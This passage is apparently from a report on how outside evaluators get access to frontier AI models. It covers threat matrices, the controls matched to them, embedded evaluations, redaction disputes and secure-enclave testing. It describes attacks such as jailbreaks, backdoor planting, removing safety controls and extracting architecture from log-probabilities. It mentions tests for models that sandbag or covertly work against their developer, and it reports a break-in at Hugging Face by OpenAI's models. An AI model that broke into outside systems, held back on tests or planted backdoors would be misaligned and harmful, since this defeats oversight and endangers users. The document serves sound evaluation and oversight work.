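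Charnock and colleagues separate access to the model from information about it and from the time allowed. The three affect one another. An evaluator with one week will hardly get through a large file of internal reports, while log-probabilities can partly make up for a short test by reducing the number of samples needed. But none can fully replace another. An evaluator who knows all the training data but sees only outputs will still find a backdoor very hard to detect. Charnock and colleagues suggest that AL1 may suit minor updates, AL2 a large jump in capability, and AL3 a step change or a release decision that depends on the result.

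The evidence for white-box testing comes mainly from models whose weights are public, since no outside evaluator was known to have tried it on a closed model by January 2026. The 2024 and 2026 papers are not independent of each other, because Stephen Casper worked on both. Three of the 2024 paper's authors were also at Apollo Research, an evaluator that would benefit from wider access. The argument about coverage holds regardless of who makes it, but no one has measured how much more an outsider would find with white-box access to a leading closed model.

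### The threats that each kind of access opens

A taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, has made a detailed attempt to link access to threats. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) draws on 39 experts, including staff of AI developers, evaluators, red teamers and cybersecurity specialists. Three online workshops took place between October and December 2025, and participants and other specialists reviewed drafts early in 2026. The paper covers closed models and private evaluators, but not government regulators.

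Google supported Hurel and colleagues' project, and developers have an interest in how risky outside access looks. Casper and colleagues recall that Google told EU lawmakers in 2021 that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to its source code. But Hurel and colleagues reject blanket restrictions and want protections matched to the threats of each evaluation.

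They distinguish seven categories of risk:

- model theft, by copying the weights or by training an imitation on the model's answers, which is called distillation
- capability reconstruction, in which someone learns enough about the developer's methods to build a similar model
- model manipulation, such as planting a backdoor or removing safety controls
- jailbreaks and other ways around the safeguards
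- accidental exposure
- credential compromise, in which an attacker obtains an evaluator's passwords or keys
- access persistence, in which access outlasts the agreement and someone exploits it

Weaponisation, the use of the model to cause real harm, can result from the other risks. The matrix rates kinds of access against these risks. The table shows some of its cells, with a dash for combinations that are not applicable according to the paper.

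| Access | Theft | Manipulation | Jailbreak | Accidental exposure | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and outputs | Medium | – | High | Low | Medium |
| Reading internals | High | – | Medium | High | – |
| Writing to internals | Medium | High | High | Medium | High |
| Evaluation data and results | – | Low | Medium | High | – |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

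A high rating means the access is a primary route for the attack, which would be much harder without it. A medium rating means the access helps the attack meaningfully, and a low rating means it contributes only indirectly. Reading the model's internals rates high for theft because it can include reading the weights. Queries rate medium for theft because they allow distillation. The ratings don't measure how likely an attack is or how much damage it would do.

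An evaluator's access can fall under several rows, so a developer should find every row that applies and take the highest rating in each column. For example, reading internals has a lower jailbreak rating than sending queries because its row covers only the reading, but an evaluator who can inspect activations can almost always send prompts too.

Hurel and colleagues conclude that write access to a model's internals carries the highest risk. They rate it high for manipulation, jailbreaks, weaponisation and persistence, because someone who can change the weights can remove the model's refusals or plant a backdoor that affects every later user. Queries and evaluation data carry the lowest overall risk, but every kind of access carries some.

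This is hard to reconcile with Charnock and colleagues, who put fine-tuning in AL2 and consider AL2 unlikely to pose significant security risks. The risk depends largely on which copy of the model the evaluator changes. If the developer hosts a separate copy for the test and deletes it afterwards, a backdoor in that copy reaches no customers. The evaluator can still use a model that may answer hazardous questions, so the jailbreak and weaponisation ratings apply until the copy is deleted. No test in the first table requires an evaluator to alter the version that customers use.

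Hurel and colleagues describe their ratings as indicative and say that some of the threats are hypothetical, but that it is difficult to tell which, partly because companies disclose few incidents. Most of their real examples come from outside model evaluation, such as criminals who stole access tokens from a sales chatbot's connection to customer databases. In the closest case, Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and the full weights appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. The leak is a good reason to keep weights on the developer's servers, but it is weak evidence about the danger of an API because Meta had sent out the files themselves.

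### Controls and who bears them

For each threat, Hurel and colleagues list controls of three types. These are some of them.

| Threat | Technical | Procedural | Contractual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Environments that block exports; watermarked outputs | Limits on API access; session logs; staff screening | Duty to destroy data |
| Capability reconstruction | Endpoints scoped to the task | Need-to-know approval; review of query patterns | Ban on logging data for distillation |
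| Jailbreak | Fine-tuning in a sandbox | Time-limited red-team window | Responsible disclosure agreement |
| Weaponisation | Access tiers by clearance or scope | Vetting of the evaluator | Report dangerous capabilities within a set number of hours |
| Accidental exposure | Secure handling environments | Security training | Duty to report incidents |
| Credential compromise | Hardware security keys | Monitoring for unusual activity | Security assessment before access begins |
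| Access persistence | Credentials that expire automatically | Regular access checks | End date in the contract |

The developer is responsible for all the technical controls. The developer and evaluator share responsibility for the contractual and procedural controls, except that the developer alone approves requests and reviews query patterns to prevent capability reconstruction.

A scoped endpoint is a connection that returns only what a particular task needs. It is particularly useful for log-probabilities, which can reveal details of a model's architecture. In its last step, a typical language model multiplies an internal list of d numbers by a fixed matrix to get a score for each of perhaps 100,000 pieces of text. However many prompts an evaluator sends, the lists of scores span at most d dimensions, so someone who collects enough complete lists can work out d, the internal width of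 the model. Charnock and colleagues cite research that recovered architectural details from log-probabilities. An endpoint that returns only the probabilities of "yes" and "no" would reveal far less and would still be enough for a yes/no test.

Activations pose a similar problem. If a layer turns an input h into Wh, where W is its matrix of weights, anyone with enough pairs of h and Wh can solve for W. Casper and colleagues therefore warn that a ban on sharing weights is neither necessary nor sufficient, because sharing a small subset of weights may be harmless, while sharing some calculated values can allow reconstruction. They suggest letting the developer object to a particular request and having someone adjudicate. They also discuss giving evaluators full access to a mock model and mock data, so that they can write and debug their tests before submitting them to run on the real model.

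Rate limits cap the number of queries per hour or day, which slows distillation. Charnock and colleagues warn that the limits on commercial products may also prevent evaluators from getting statistically significant results. In the example above, a cap of 1,000 queries a day would stretch the 240 runs over 240 days, while an evaluator with log-probabilities could finish in one day, so a tight rate limit can be a reason to grant deeper access. Hurel and colleagues recommend limiting API access but give no figures, so the parties have to calculate the cap from the number of questions, the repetitions and a margin for failed runs.

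Time limits involve the same trade-off. Credentials that expire automatically end access even if nobody remembers to cancel them, but evaluators keep any files they have already copied. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators given one to three weeks can usually find only obvious weaknesses because they do not have time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. Longer access takes up more of the developer's staff time and may delay the release. The model may also change during testing, so the tested version may differ from the one on sale.

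Vetting covers the evaluator's staff and its security, and may exclude small evaluators that cannot afford the required protections. Casper and colleagues argue that the developer's own employees may be more likely than auditors to carry know-how to a rival, because AI companies regularly recruit from one another.

The list has no row for model manipulation, the main threat that write access adds. Only sandboxed fine-tuning, listed under jailbreaks, comes close to covering it. The list also favours the developer, as do most of the proposals that Bucknall and colleagues reviewed, because session logs and reviews of query patterns can expose the test questions to the developer. A developer could monitor the number and timing of queries without reading them, but it would then miss an evaluator who stayed within the limits and asked for something outside the agreement.

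### What the EU code requires

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and its Code of Practice offers a voluntary way to meet them. The chairs who led the drafting assumed that about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, according to their statement printed with Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The rules took effect on 2 August 2025. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement, which can include demands for access to models.

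A company that signs the Code must have qualified independent evaluators assess its model for systemic risk. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), a company is exempt if it has already shown the model to be as safe as a comparable one or cannot find evaluators after reasonable efforts. The evaluators must follow strict security and confidentiality protocols. In return, they receive adequate access, which can include activations, gradients, logits, reasoning traces and the versions of the model with the fewest safety measures. Charnock and colleagues add that the Code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. The Code also calls for access to system prompts, training data and past test results where they suit the risk and the method.

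The Code does not specify which access a particular test needs. "Appropriate" may mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, which Charnock and colleagues match to AL1, AL2 and AL3 respectively. On their reading, a developer could start with black-box access. The Code's examples suggest more, since they include full activations and gradients, which belong to AL3. Its rules on elicitation (bringing out a model's full ability) also require at least the state of the art. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) includes fine-tuning among the examples, and AL1 does not allow it. A developer can reply that examples are not requirements and that the Code calls for scrutiny in proportion to the risk. Both readings are defensible, so an evaluator cannot rely on the Code to settle a dispute about gradients.

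The contract should list each function the evaluator gets, with its limits, instead of naming an access level, because papers define the levels differently. Charnock and colleagues put raw reasoning traces in AL1, while Hurel and colleagues put them in AL2. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as a white-box technique, but the other two papers, both later, allow it at the grey-box level.

### An access decision for the running example

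Suppose the developer plans to claim that its model, without safeguards, would answer fewer than 700 of the evaluator's 1,000 questions correctly. The parties could agree on the following terms.

| Item | Decision |
|---|---|
| Access granted | "Yes" or "no" answers from the helpful-only version, with filters off |
| Access refused | Free text, log-probabilities, fine-tuning and internals |
| Main threats | Misuse of the helpful-only version; distillation; stolen credentials; the developer reading the questions |
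| Rate limit | Ten runs, or 10,000 queries, at 500 a day |
| Time limit | 20 business days, after which the credentials expire |
| People | Two named testers, both vetted, with hardware keys |
| Result | One score, averaged over the ten runs and rounded |

With the 0.6 chance assumed earlier, ten runs reduce the random error to about five questions. A score of 620 would comfortably support the claim, but a score of 697 would not, and the parties would then have a specific reason to make the endpoint also return the probabilities of "yes" and "no".

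The narrow endpoint also changes the ratings in the matrix. Ten thousand yes/no answers contain at most 10,000 bits, while the weights contain 5.6 trillion, so distillation is no longer a serious threat. The helpful-only version cannot write out a dangerous procedure if the endpoint returns a single word. A tester could still use the quota to ask about such a procedure one detail at a time. To prevent that, the evaluator can fix the question file in advance, and the endpoint can reject any question not in it.

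The score would measure how well the model answered, which may be worse than it could do. Reasoning traces might reveal that it held back on purpose, but they could also repeat the questions, and under the labels neither party may read a transcript. None of these limits hides the questions from a developer that hosts the endpoint, so the parties need an enclave for that.

The red team, by contrast, has to test the model with the safeguards on, and it needs free-text answers because a one-word answer would not show what an attack had extracted. Session logging is less of a risk for the red team because it has no secret question set, but the logs will contain working attacks and need protection of their own. Its contract should also set a deadline, in hours, for reporting a successful attack to the developer.

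## Letting evaluators work inside the developer and agreeing what they may publish

An evaluator who can only query an endpoint that returns "yes" or "no" cannot find out whether a developer's staff respond to alarms or whether its monitoring covers every internal use of a model. That requires reading code, logs and internal documents that no developer would send out. In an embedded evaluation, the evaluator reads them while working inside the developer, with access close to an employee's. The files stay within the trust boundary, but evaluators still remember what they read after they leave, and they write a report about it. The parties therefore have to agree on how the evaluators work on site and what they may publish afterwards.

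Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains why a developer might accept this. Anthropic cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. The evaluators examine this information on the public's behalf and publish their conclusions. Anthropic adds that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate.

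### Controls on site

If the developer issues the evaluators a laptop, it can decide which systems they can open, block copying and log what they do. When the work ends, the developer keeps the laptop and every file on it. But the developer may also be able to read the evaluators' notes, draft findings and any private tests they run.

An escort stops visitors from entering unrelated areas or photographing screens, but also sees which files they open and whom they ask to meet. Reuters reported in October 2026 that developers and evaluators were discussing whether company employees should observe embedded teams as they work. Constant observation is practical for a visit of a few days, but over months it would take a lot of staff time and reveal the evaluators' line of inquiry before they had finished.

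A stricter option is a clean room, here meaning a locked room with computers that have no internet connection. Visitors may not bring phones or storage devices, and someone checks their notes before they leave. Lawyers in American patent cases often inspect an opponent's source code under similar conditions and may print only limited extracts. A clean room works well for reading a fixed set of documents but less well for experiments on a large model, which need the developer's computing cluster and often the evaluator's own software.

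Interviews are harder to control because a conversation leaves no file to inspect. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that under Apollo Research's November 2026 agreement with OpenAI, OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest candidates. If other employees approach Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objects that employees are the people who tell outsiders what they have missed. She also criticises the lack of access to Slack, where staff message one another. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not selected, and that no standards for embedded evaluations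 exist yet.

Von Arx's objection is strongest for failures of procedure. A log may show that an alarm went off, but evaluators may need the engineer on duty to explain why nobody acted. An engineer worried about the company's conduct is unlikely to speak freely if the company must hear about the conversation first.

The agreement, as Mowshowitz quotes it, also bars Apollo from publishing information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentions that a monitoring program was switched off for a week, Apollo can publish this if the logs show the gap. Otherwise it has to ask OpenAI for confirmation, and if OpenAI declines, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. This rule keeps rumours and misunderstandings out of the report, but asking for confirmation could reveal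 which employee had talked.

Confidentiality terms still apply after the evaluators finish their work. Reuters saw a contract that can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Technology companies use such clauses routinely, but in an evaluation the effect depends heavily on how the contract defines "confidential". If the term means everything that is not already public, it covers every new finding, and the developer can veto publication. A narrower clause would list the protected subjects and set a deadline for objections.

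Developers have also discussed barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This is milder than the Brewer–Nash rule, which has no time limit, but it doesn't stop colleagues from talking to each other. METR has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so under such a ban it would need two separate teams with a barrier between them. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes "cool off periods" among its protocols, a term that usually means a wait before someone may take up conflicting work. A longer wait protects secrets better but reduces how many people are available for evaluations.

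### The pilot at OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI and tested several of these controls there from 21 July to 11 August 2026. According to the two organisations, whose account Reuters reported on 22 October, the researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. They had escorts on site and used OpenAI's devices, which "never left the premises".

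OpenAI received the full 61-page internal report. METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary and gave OpenAI the right to redact sensitive information from it. They found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the ones affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

Unlike in some earlier evaluations, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. Readers of the summary therefore cannot tell whether a missing detail was unimportant, unknown or removed. The two organisations said they expected more transparency in future. The summary describes the monitoring system as of 21 July or earlier, and OpenAI was already expanding that system during the exercise.

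The pilot produced new findings in at most six person-weeks of work, which is encouraging. But nobody ran the same investigation from outside the developer, so we don't know how many of the findings depended on working inside it.

METR and Redwood had more trouble investigating the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's models at another company, Hugging Face. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits. Reuters reports that the researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that the team had so much material that it delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement it considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. Evaluators on site still depend on the developer for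 complete records and need enough time to read them.

### The dispute over publication

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed within days that assessors should have "editorial independence". But on 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two unnamed people familiar with the talks cited by Reuters. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed.

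Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, criteria and conclusions and decided what to publish. It reserved the right to comment on and approve new firms' reports while those firms learned how its models operate and built a working relationship with it.

OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports. It described its standard practice as redacting confidential information and letting evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. That differs from the terms of the summer pilot and from how OpenAI handled METR's (2026) June evaluation of its GPT-5.6 Sol model. METR noted in that post that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required review and approval of it. OpenAI may have changed its practice by October, but evaluators had reason to want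 the new one in writing. Constantin (2026) reported in September, in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, that OpenAI had also asked for time to fix problems before publication.

In a public letter, the evaluators asked for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation as minimum conditions. More than 200 researchers signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. On 14 October, METR separately proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about redactions and limits on access, according to CNA.

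No law or common standard sets the terms on which evaluators work inside developers and publish their findings. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and leading AI executives signed in late September, lists independent evaluation as one of its four safety measures but does not specify how to conduct it. The terms therefore depend on contracts with the companies, which also choose their evaluators. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so.

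METR and Redwood described a version of this pressure in their work on the Hugging Face incident. They changed their report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. They stood by the findings and said that, apart from OpenAI's redactions, nothing important to their conclusions had been removed. But they also said that when drafting, editing and redacting, they took into account the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. This pressure would remain even if a developer gave up its veto. A legal duty to admit evaluators would reduce it, although a developer could still look for a more lenient evaluator.

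### The agreements of October and November 2026

Anthropic announced three tiers of access for evaluators on 15 October. CNA reports that evaluators in the first tier conduct narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge publicly. Third-tier evaluators also get employee-like access and have similar publication rights. METR is in the third tier, so Anthropic cannot veto its findings but can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can question the redactions publicly as long as it does not reveal the redacted information.

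SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first tier, and Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after its current review. Starting with a small task is reasonable, but a new evaluator whose future access depends on its first report has a reason to avoid offending the developer. Anthropic's arrangement with Faculty, the consultancy Accenture's AI business, is also at an early stage. Anthropic named Faculty its first embedded evaluator in September, before the two had agreed what Faculty could see or how it would report.

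OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. The table also draws on CNA, Mowshowitz and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

| Evaluator and developer | Subject | Publication and other terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | No veto; narrow redactions that METR may question publicly |
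| SecureBio at Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Anthropic must approve publication |
| Faculty at Anthropic | Model evaluations, adversarial testing and whether models behave as intended | More limited access and publication rights than METR's |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports, subject to redaction |
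| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a further test of monitoring | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed run and access |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; redactions; no published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers; will also publish findings |

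Transluce will start in early December with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI pays for computing. Transluce can request more access during the pilot, and it will report publicly which requests OpenAI approved or declined and how those decisions affected its conclusions. An evaluator can use such a record to show the limits of its work without revealing secrets.

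The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is serious because some of the gravest risks may arise while a developer uses a model internally, as Apollo Research argued in September. If Transluce found that a test had missed deception in an unreleased model, it could not include that finding in the public report. OpenAI's board-level Safety and Security Committee would still receive the unredacted findings.

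Apollo had also argued that meaningful outside testing requires the same access as an employee, but its own agreement covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information because of security risks, intellectual property or technical infeasibility, but has promised not to do so simply because the information is unfavourable. Outsiders have no obvious way to check that promise, since a document can be both commercially sensitive and unfavourable.

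OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says that its access is not comparable. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the agreements do not meet the commitment, and he compares Goodfire's role to contract work. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate. It also notes that OpenAI has acknowledged that METR's assessment will be less expansive than METR had proposed. OpenAI told the US broadcaster NPR that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

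### When a trade secret is also evidence of risk

Redaction is easiest when the secret, such as a server's name, has no bearing on the finding. Disputes arise over information that readers need to judge the danger but that rivals could copy. METR faced this problem when it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research and development. Faster development can leave less time for safety work, so the speedup is relevant to risk, but explaining its causes could help a rival speed up too.

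METR estimated that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The work was separate from METR's embedded evaluation at Anthropic and began well before it. Its terms let Anthropic redact any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to say so, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

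Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions, arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could serve as a roadmap for other developers, which would worsen the risks that worried METR. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check. His argument about risk is plausible, but it also favours Anthropic's commercial interests, and readers cannot weigh the two motives without seeing the evidence.

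METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A developer's veto would have been the worst arrangement for this case, because a developer could approve the first finding and block the second, and readers would not know that anything was missing. Redactions that the evaluator may not disclose, as in the summer pilot at OpenAI, carry a similar danger.

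If the evaluator can disclose the redactions, readers know that something is missing and whether the conclusions depend on it. They still have to trust the evaluator's reading of the hidden evidence. METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a second expert might have read it differently. METR also found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing what it had agreed to withhold.

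A neutral reviewer could read the full report and rule on each disputed passage. In this case, the reviewer might let METR publish a measurement of the speed-up but remove the technique behind it. The reviewer would need to be able to recognise a real trade secret and have no stake in the outcome, and few people meet both requirements. The closest arrangement in the 2026 agreements is Transluce's right to take disputes about redactions to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. Transluce describes the committee as independent, but it is part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, and the terms do not explicitly make its decisions binding on the company. An arbitrator appointed by both sides would be more clearly neutral.

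A full report to a regulator would give the evidence to a body that could compare several developers and, if the law allowed, order changes. But the public might learn no more than before. Governments can also hold back awkward findings, as with the unpublished US report on the 139 attacks. The regulator would also be one more place the secrets could leak from.

| Rule | What the public would learn about the speed-up | Who could check the evidence |
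|---|---|---|
| Developer veto | Only what the developer approves | Developer and evaluator |
| Redaction, which the evaluator may disclose | The conclusion, and that key evidence is missing | Developer and evaluator |
| Neutral reviewer | The conclusion and any evidence the reviewer releases | The reviewer as well |
| Full report to a regulator | Whatever the regulator or evaluator may publish | The regulator as well |

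The parties can combine these rules, for example by publishing a report with disclosed redactions and giving an outside body the full copy. This would suit a case like Anthropic's, because readers would learn the conclusion and someone other than METR could check the reasoning. The outside body could be a regulator if the country has one with the necessary skills and powers, or a reviewer if it doesn't.

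### What evaluators should withhold

Evaluators sometimes have good reasons of their own to leave things out. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's industry department in a series by an international network of AI testing bodies, recommends transparency by default, with three exceptions:

- datasets with dangerous content, such as detailed questions and answers about making weapons
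- findings from adversarial testing that would help malicious actors
- test sets that could end up in the training data of later models

For a dangerous dataset, ISED advises evaluators to describe how they created and validated it, and possibly to include invented examples. The evaluator in the running example could publish the score with its margin of error, explain how experts wrote and checked the 1,000 questions, and show a few harmless questions in the same format. Readers could then partly judge the test without seeing the hazardous material.

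How much to withhold also depends on the audience. ISED distinguishes three audiences: the public, trusted bodies such as governments and oversight organisations, and the developer, which may need detailed findings to fix weaknesses. An evaluator could therefore share a working attack with the developer and a government institute but leave it out of the public report. A published report should also state whether the evaluator or the developer removed a passage, because a reader may trust one more than the other.

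Although the developer needs detail, it does not need the private questions. ISED recommends withholding a large proportion of test questions, because a developer could use a released test set to generate similar material and train on it. Experts still disagree about how large that proportion should be.

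## Running private test questions on a private model in protected hardware

An evaluator can test a developer's model without seeing its weights or revealing the test questions to the developer if both parties send their material to an enclave. An enclave, often called a trusted execution environment (TEE), is a hardware-protected environment whose memory is encrypted to keep the machine's own operator from reading it. A program inside the enclave runs the test and releases only what the parties have agreed to. This is called a double-blind evaluation.

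### How an enclave works

Whoever operates a computer can normally read everything in its memory. The operator can also run a different program from the one a customer asked for and send back false results. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) calls these the problems of privacy and veracity. An enclave addresses both by dividing control. A cloud company runs the chip, its manufacturer secures it, and the customer controls the data (Schneier, *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, 2025).

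The manufacturer burns unique secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a private signing key from them, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key. Anyone can then check that a signature came from a genuine chip.

The chip also creates a temporary key each time an enclave starts, uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in main memory, and destroys the key when the enclave stops. The data is unencrypted inside the processor because the model computes its answer from the actual numbers. Large models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), which are separate devices, so the protection has to cover them too. Recent NVIDIA GPUs have their own protected mode and exchange encrypted data with the main processor.

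Encryption is no help if the software inside the enclave copies the questions to the developer, so the parties need to know exactly what software is running. As the enclave starts, each layer of software measures the next before handing over control. To measure a layer is to compute its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the software changes. A common way to combine the hashes is:

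mᵢ = H(mᵢ₋₁ ‖ H(layerᵢ)), starting from m₀ = 0,

where H is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings. Each value depends on all the earlier ones, so a change to the operating system alters the final value even if the application on top is untouched. The operator cannot repair the final value afterwards, because finding other software that leads to the same hash is practically impossible.

The chip then signs a report containing the measurements, a step called attestation. The report also contains a public key that the enclave has just created, so that each party can encrypt its data for this enclave alone. To prevent the operator from reusing an old report, it also includes a random number chosen by the party that requested it.

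A measurement is a hash, so identifying the software it represents requires building that software from its source code and comparing the hashes. This works only with reproducible builds, which produce an identical file every time. One honest person who rebuilds the software and publishes a different hash is enough to expose a substitution. Nobody outside the manufacturer can rebuild the lowest layers, such as the processor's internal code, because their source is secret. Trask and colleagues point out that users already have to trust the manufacturer for the signature, and that these layers are the same for every customer, so an operator cannot alter them to target one customer.

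Before sending any data, each party checks that:

1. the signature leads back to the manufacturer's certificate
2. the report contains the party's own random number
3. every measurement matches the software the party has agreed to

Attestation identifies the software but does not show that it is safe. If the approved software allowed remote login, an administrator could log in after the check and change the program. The parties therefore need an operating system that allows no remote login and no access by keyboard or screen. They also need applications that cannot send messages to arbitrary destinations.

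### The seven steps

Protecting two customers from each other is harder than protecting one customer from a cloud company. The developer and the evaluator each bring code as well as data, and the code may reveal the model's architecture or the evaluator's scoring method. Trask and colleagues describe a procedure built on PySyft, an open-source library from the nonprofit OpenMined.

1. The developer prepares the weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator prepares the questions and the scoring code.
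2. One of them rents and starts the enclave. That party can switch it off but has no other special power over it.
3. Both request an attestation report and check it.
4. If they need to, each supplies a mock version of its secret material for the other to work with.
5. Both upload their real code and data, hiding parts of the code if they wish.
6. Each reviews the other's code and approves or rejects it.
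7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the code and sends the result to one or both of them, as agreed.

Mock assets let each party write and debug its code without seeing the other's secrets. In the running example, the developer could supply a tiny model with random weights that accepts the same inputs as the real one, and the evaluator could supply ten harmless yes/no questions. If the model has a standard interface, they can skip this step.

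The developer can have its code checked for leaks without revealing all of it, because programs are built from small functions, and a function that multiplies two matrices contains no trade secret. The developer can hide the order and size of its multiplications while a tool inside the enclave confirms that the hidden part uses only functions on an approved list. None of these functions can open a network connection or write data where it could leave the enclave. The evaluator learns little about the architecture but knows that the hidden code cannot send the questions out of the enclave. The evaluator can hide part of its scoring method in the same way.

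The list restricts where a developer's hidden code can send data, but not what the code computes. The code could use ordinary arithmetic to make the model give wrong answers whenever a question mentions a virus. It could also encode part of the questions in a result that the enclave is supposed to release, so the parties also need limits on outputs.

### The 2024 trial

In 2024, OpenMined tried an early version with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, then the AI Safety Institute. They used public substitutes for the private model and test questions, namely GPT-2, an old model, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a biology dataset. The enclave used an AMD processor and an NVIDIA H100 GPU in Microsoft's cloud, so neither party controlled the machine.

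Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Moving the data, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds, about 4% of that time. People spent the rest writing, reviewing and approving the computation. Beers and Toner give a much looser figure of "under two hours" for running the evaluation. The test used only five rows, so neither figure shows how long a full test would take.

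The trial did not hide everything a real evaluation would need to hide. The researcher could see the model's architecture, and Anthropic could read the evaluation code. Participants also found the amount of technical detail excessive and asked for something like the lock icon in a web browser. OpenMined later acknowledged in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the trial had not reached the main goal of having two organisations protect secrets that mattered to them.

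### The 2026 pilot with Gemini

On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a trial with real secrets. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes two tests of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small commercial model whose weights Google does not publish.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, ran one test with questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons. The questions came from a reserve set that no model had processed. They covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive hazards, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran the other test with its own private prompts, meant to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore.

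The enclave ran in Google's cloud on a machine with one NVIDIA H100 GPU, which has 80 gigabytes of memory, and an Intel processor with TDX, which protects whole virtual machines. This was enough for Flash-Lite, but the 700-gigabyte model in the running example would need at least nine of these GPUs. Trask and colleagues say their next step is clusters of protected machines.

The pilot is an advance on the 2024 trial because both sides had sensitive information to protect. It is also narrower than "world's first" may suggest. Three weeks earlier, Mitchell reported in *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests* (2026) that a similar system was available for testing medical AI models on patient data, with both the data and the model code hidden.

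### How far the pilot supports its claims

Isaac and colleagues state that Google cannot see the evaluator's prompts and the evaluator cannot see the model's weights. The technical paper on the pilot describes several points where the evaluators had to rely on Google's good faith.

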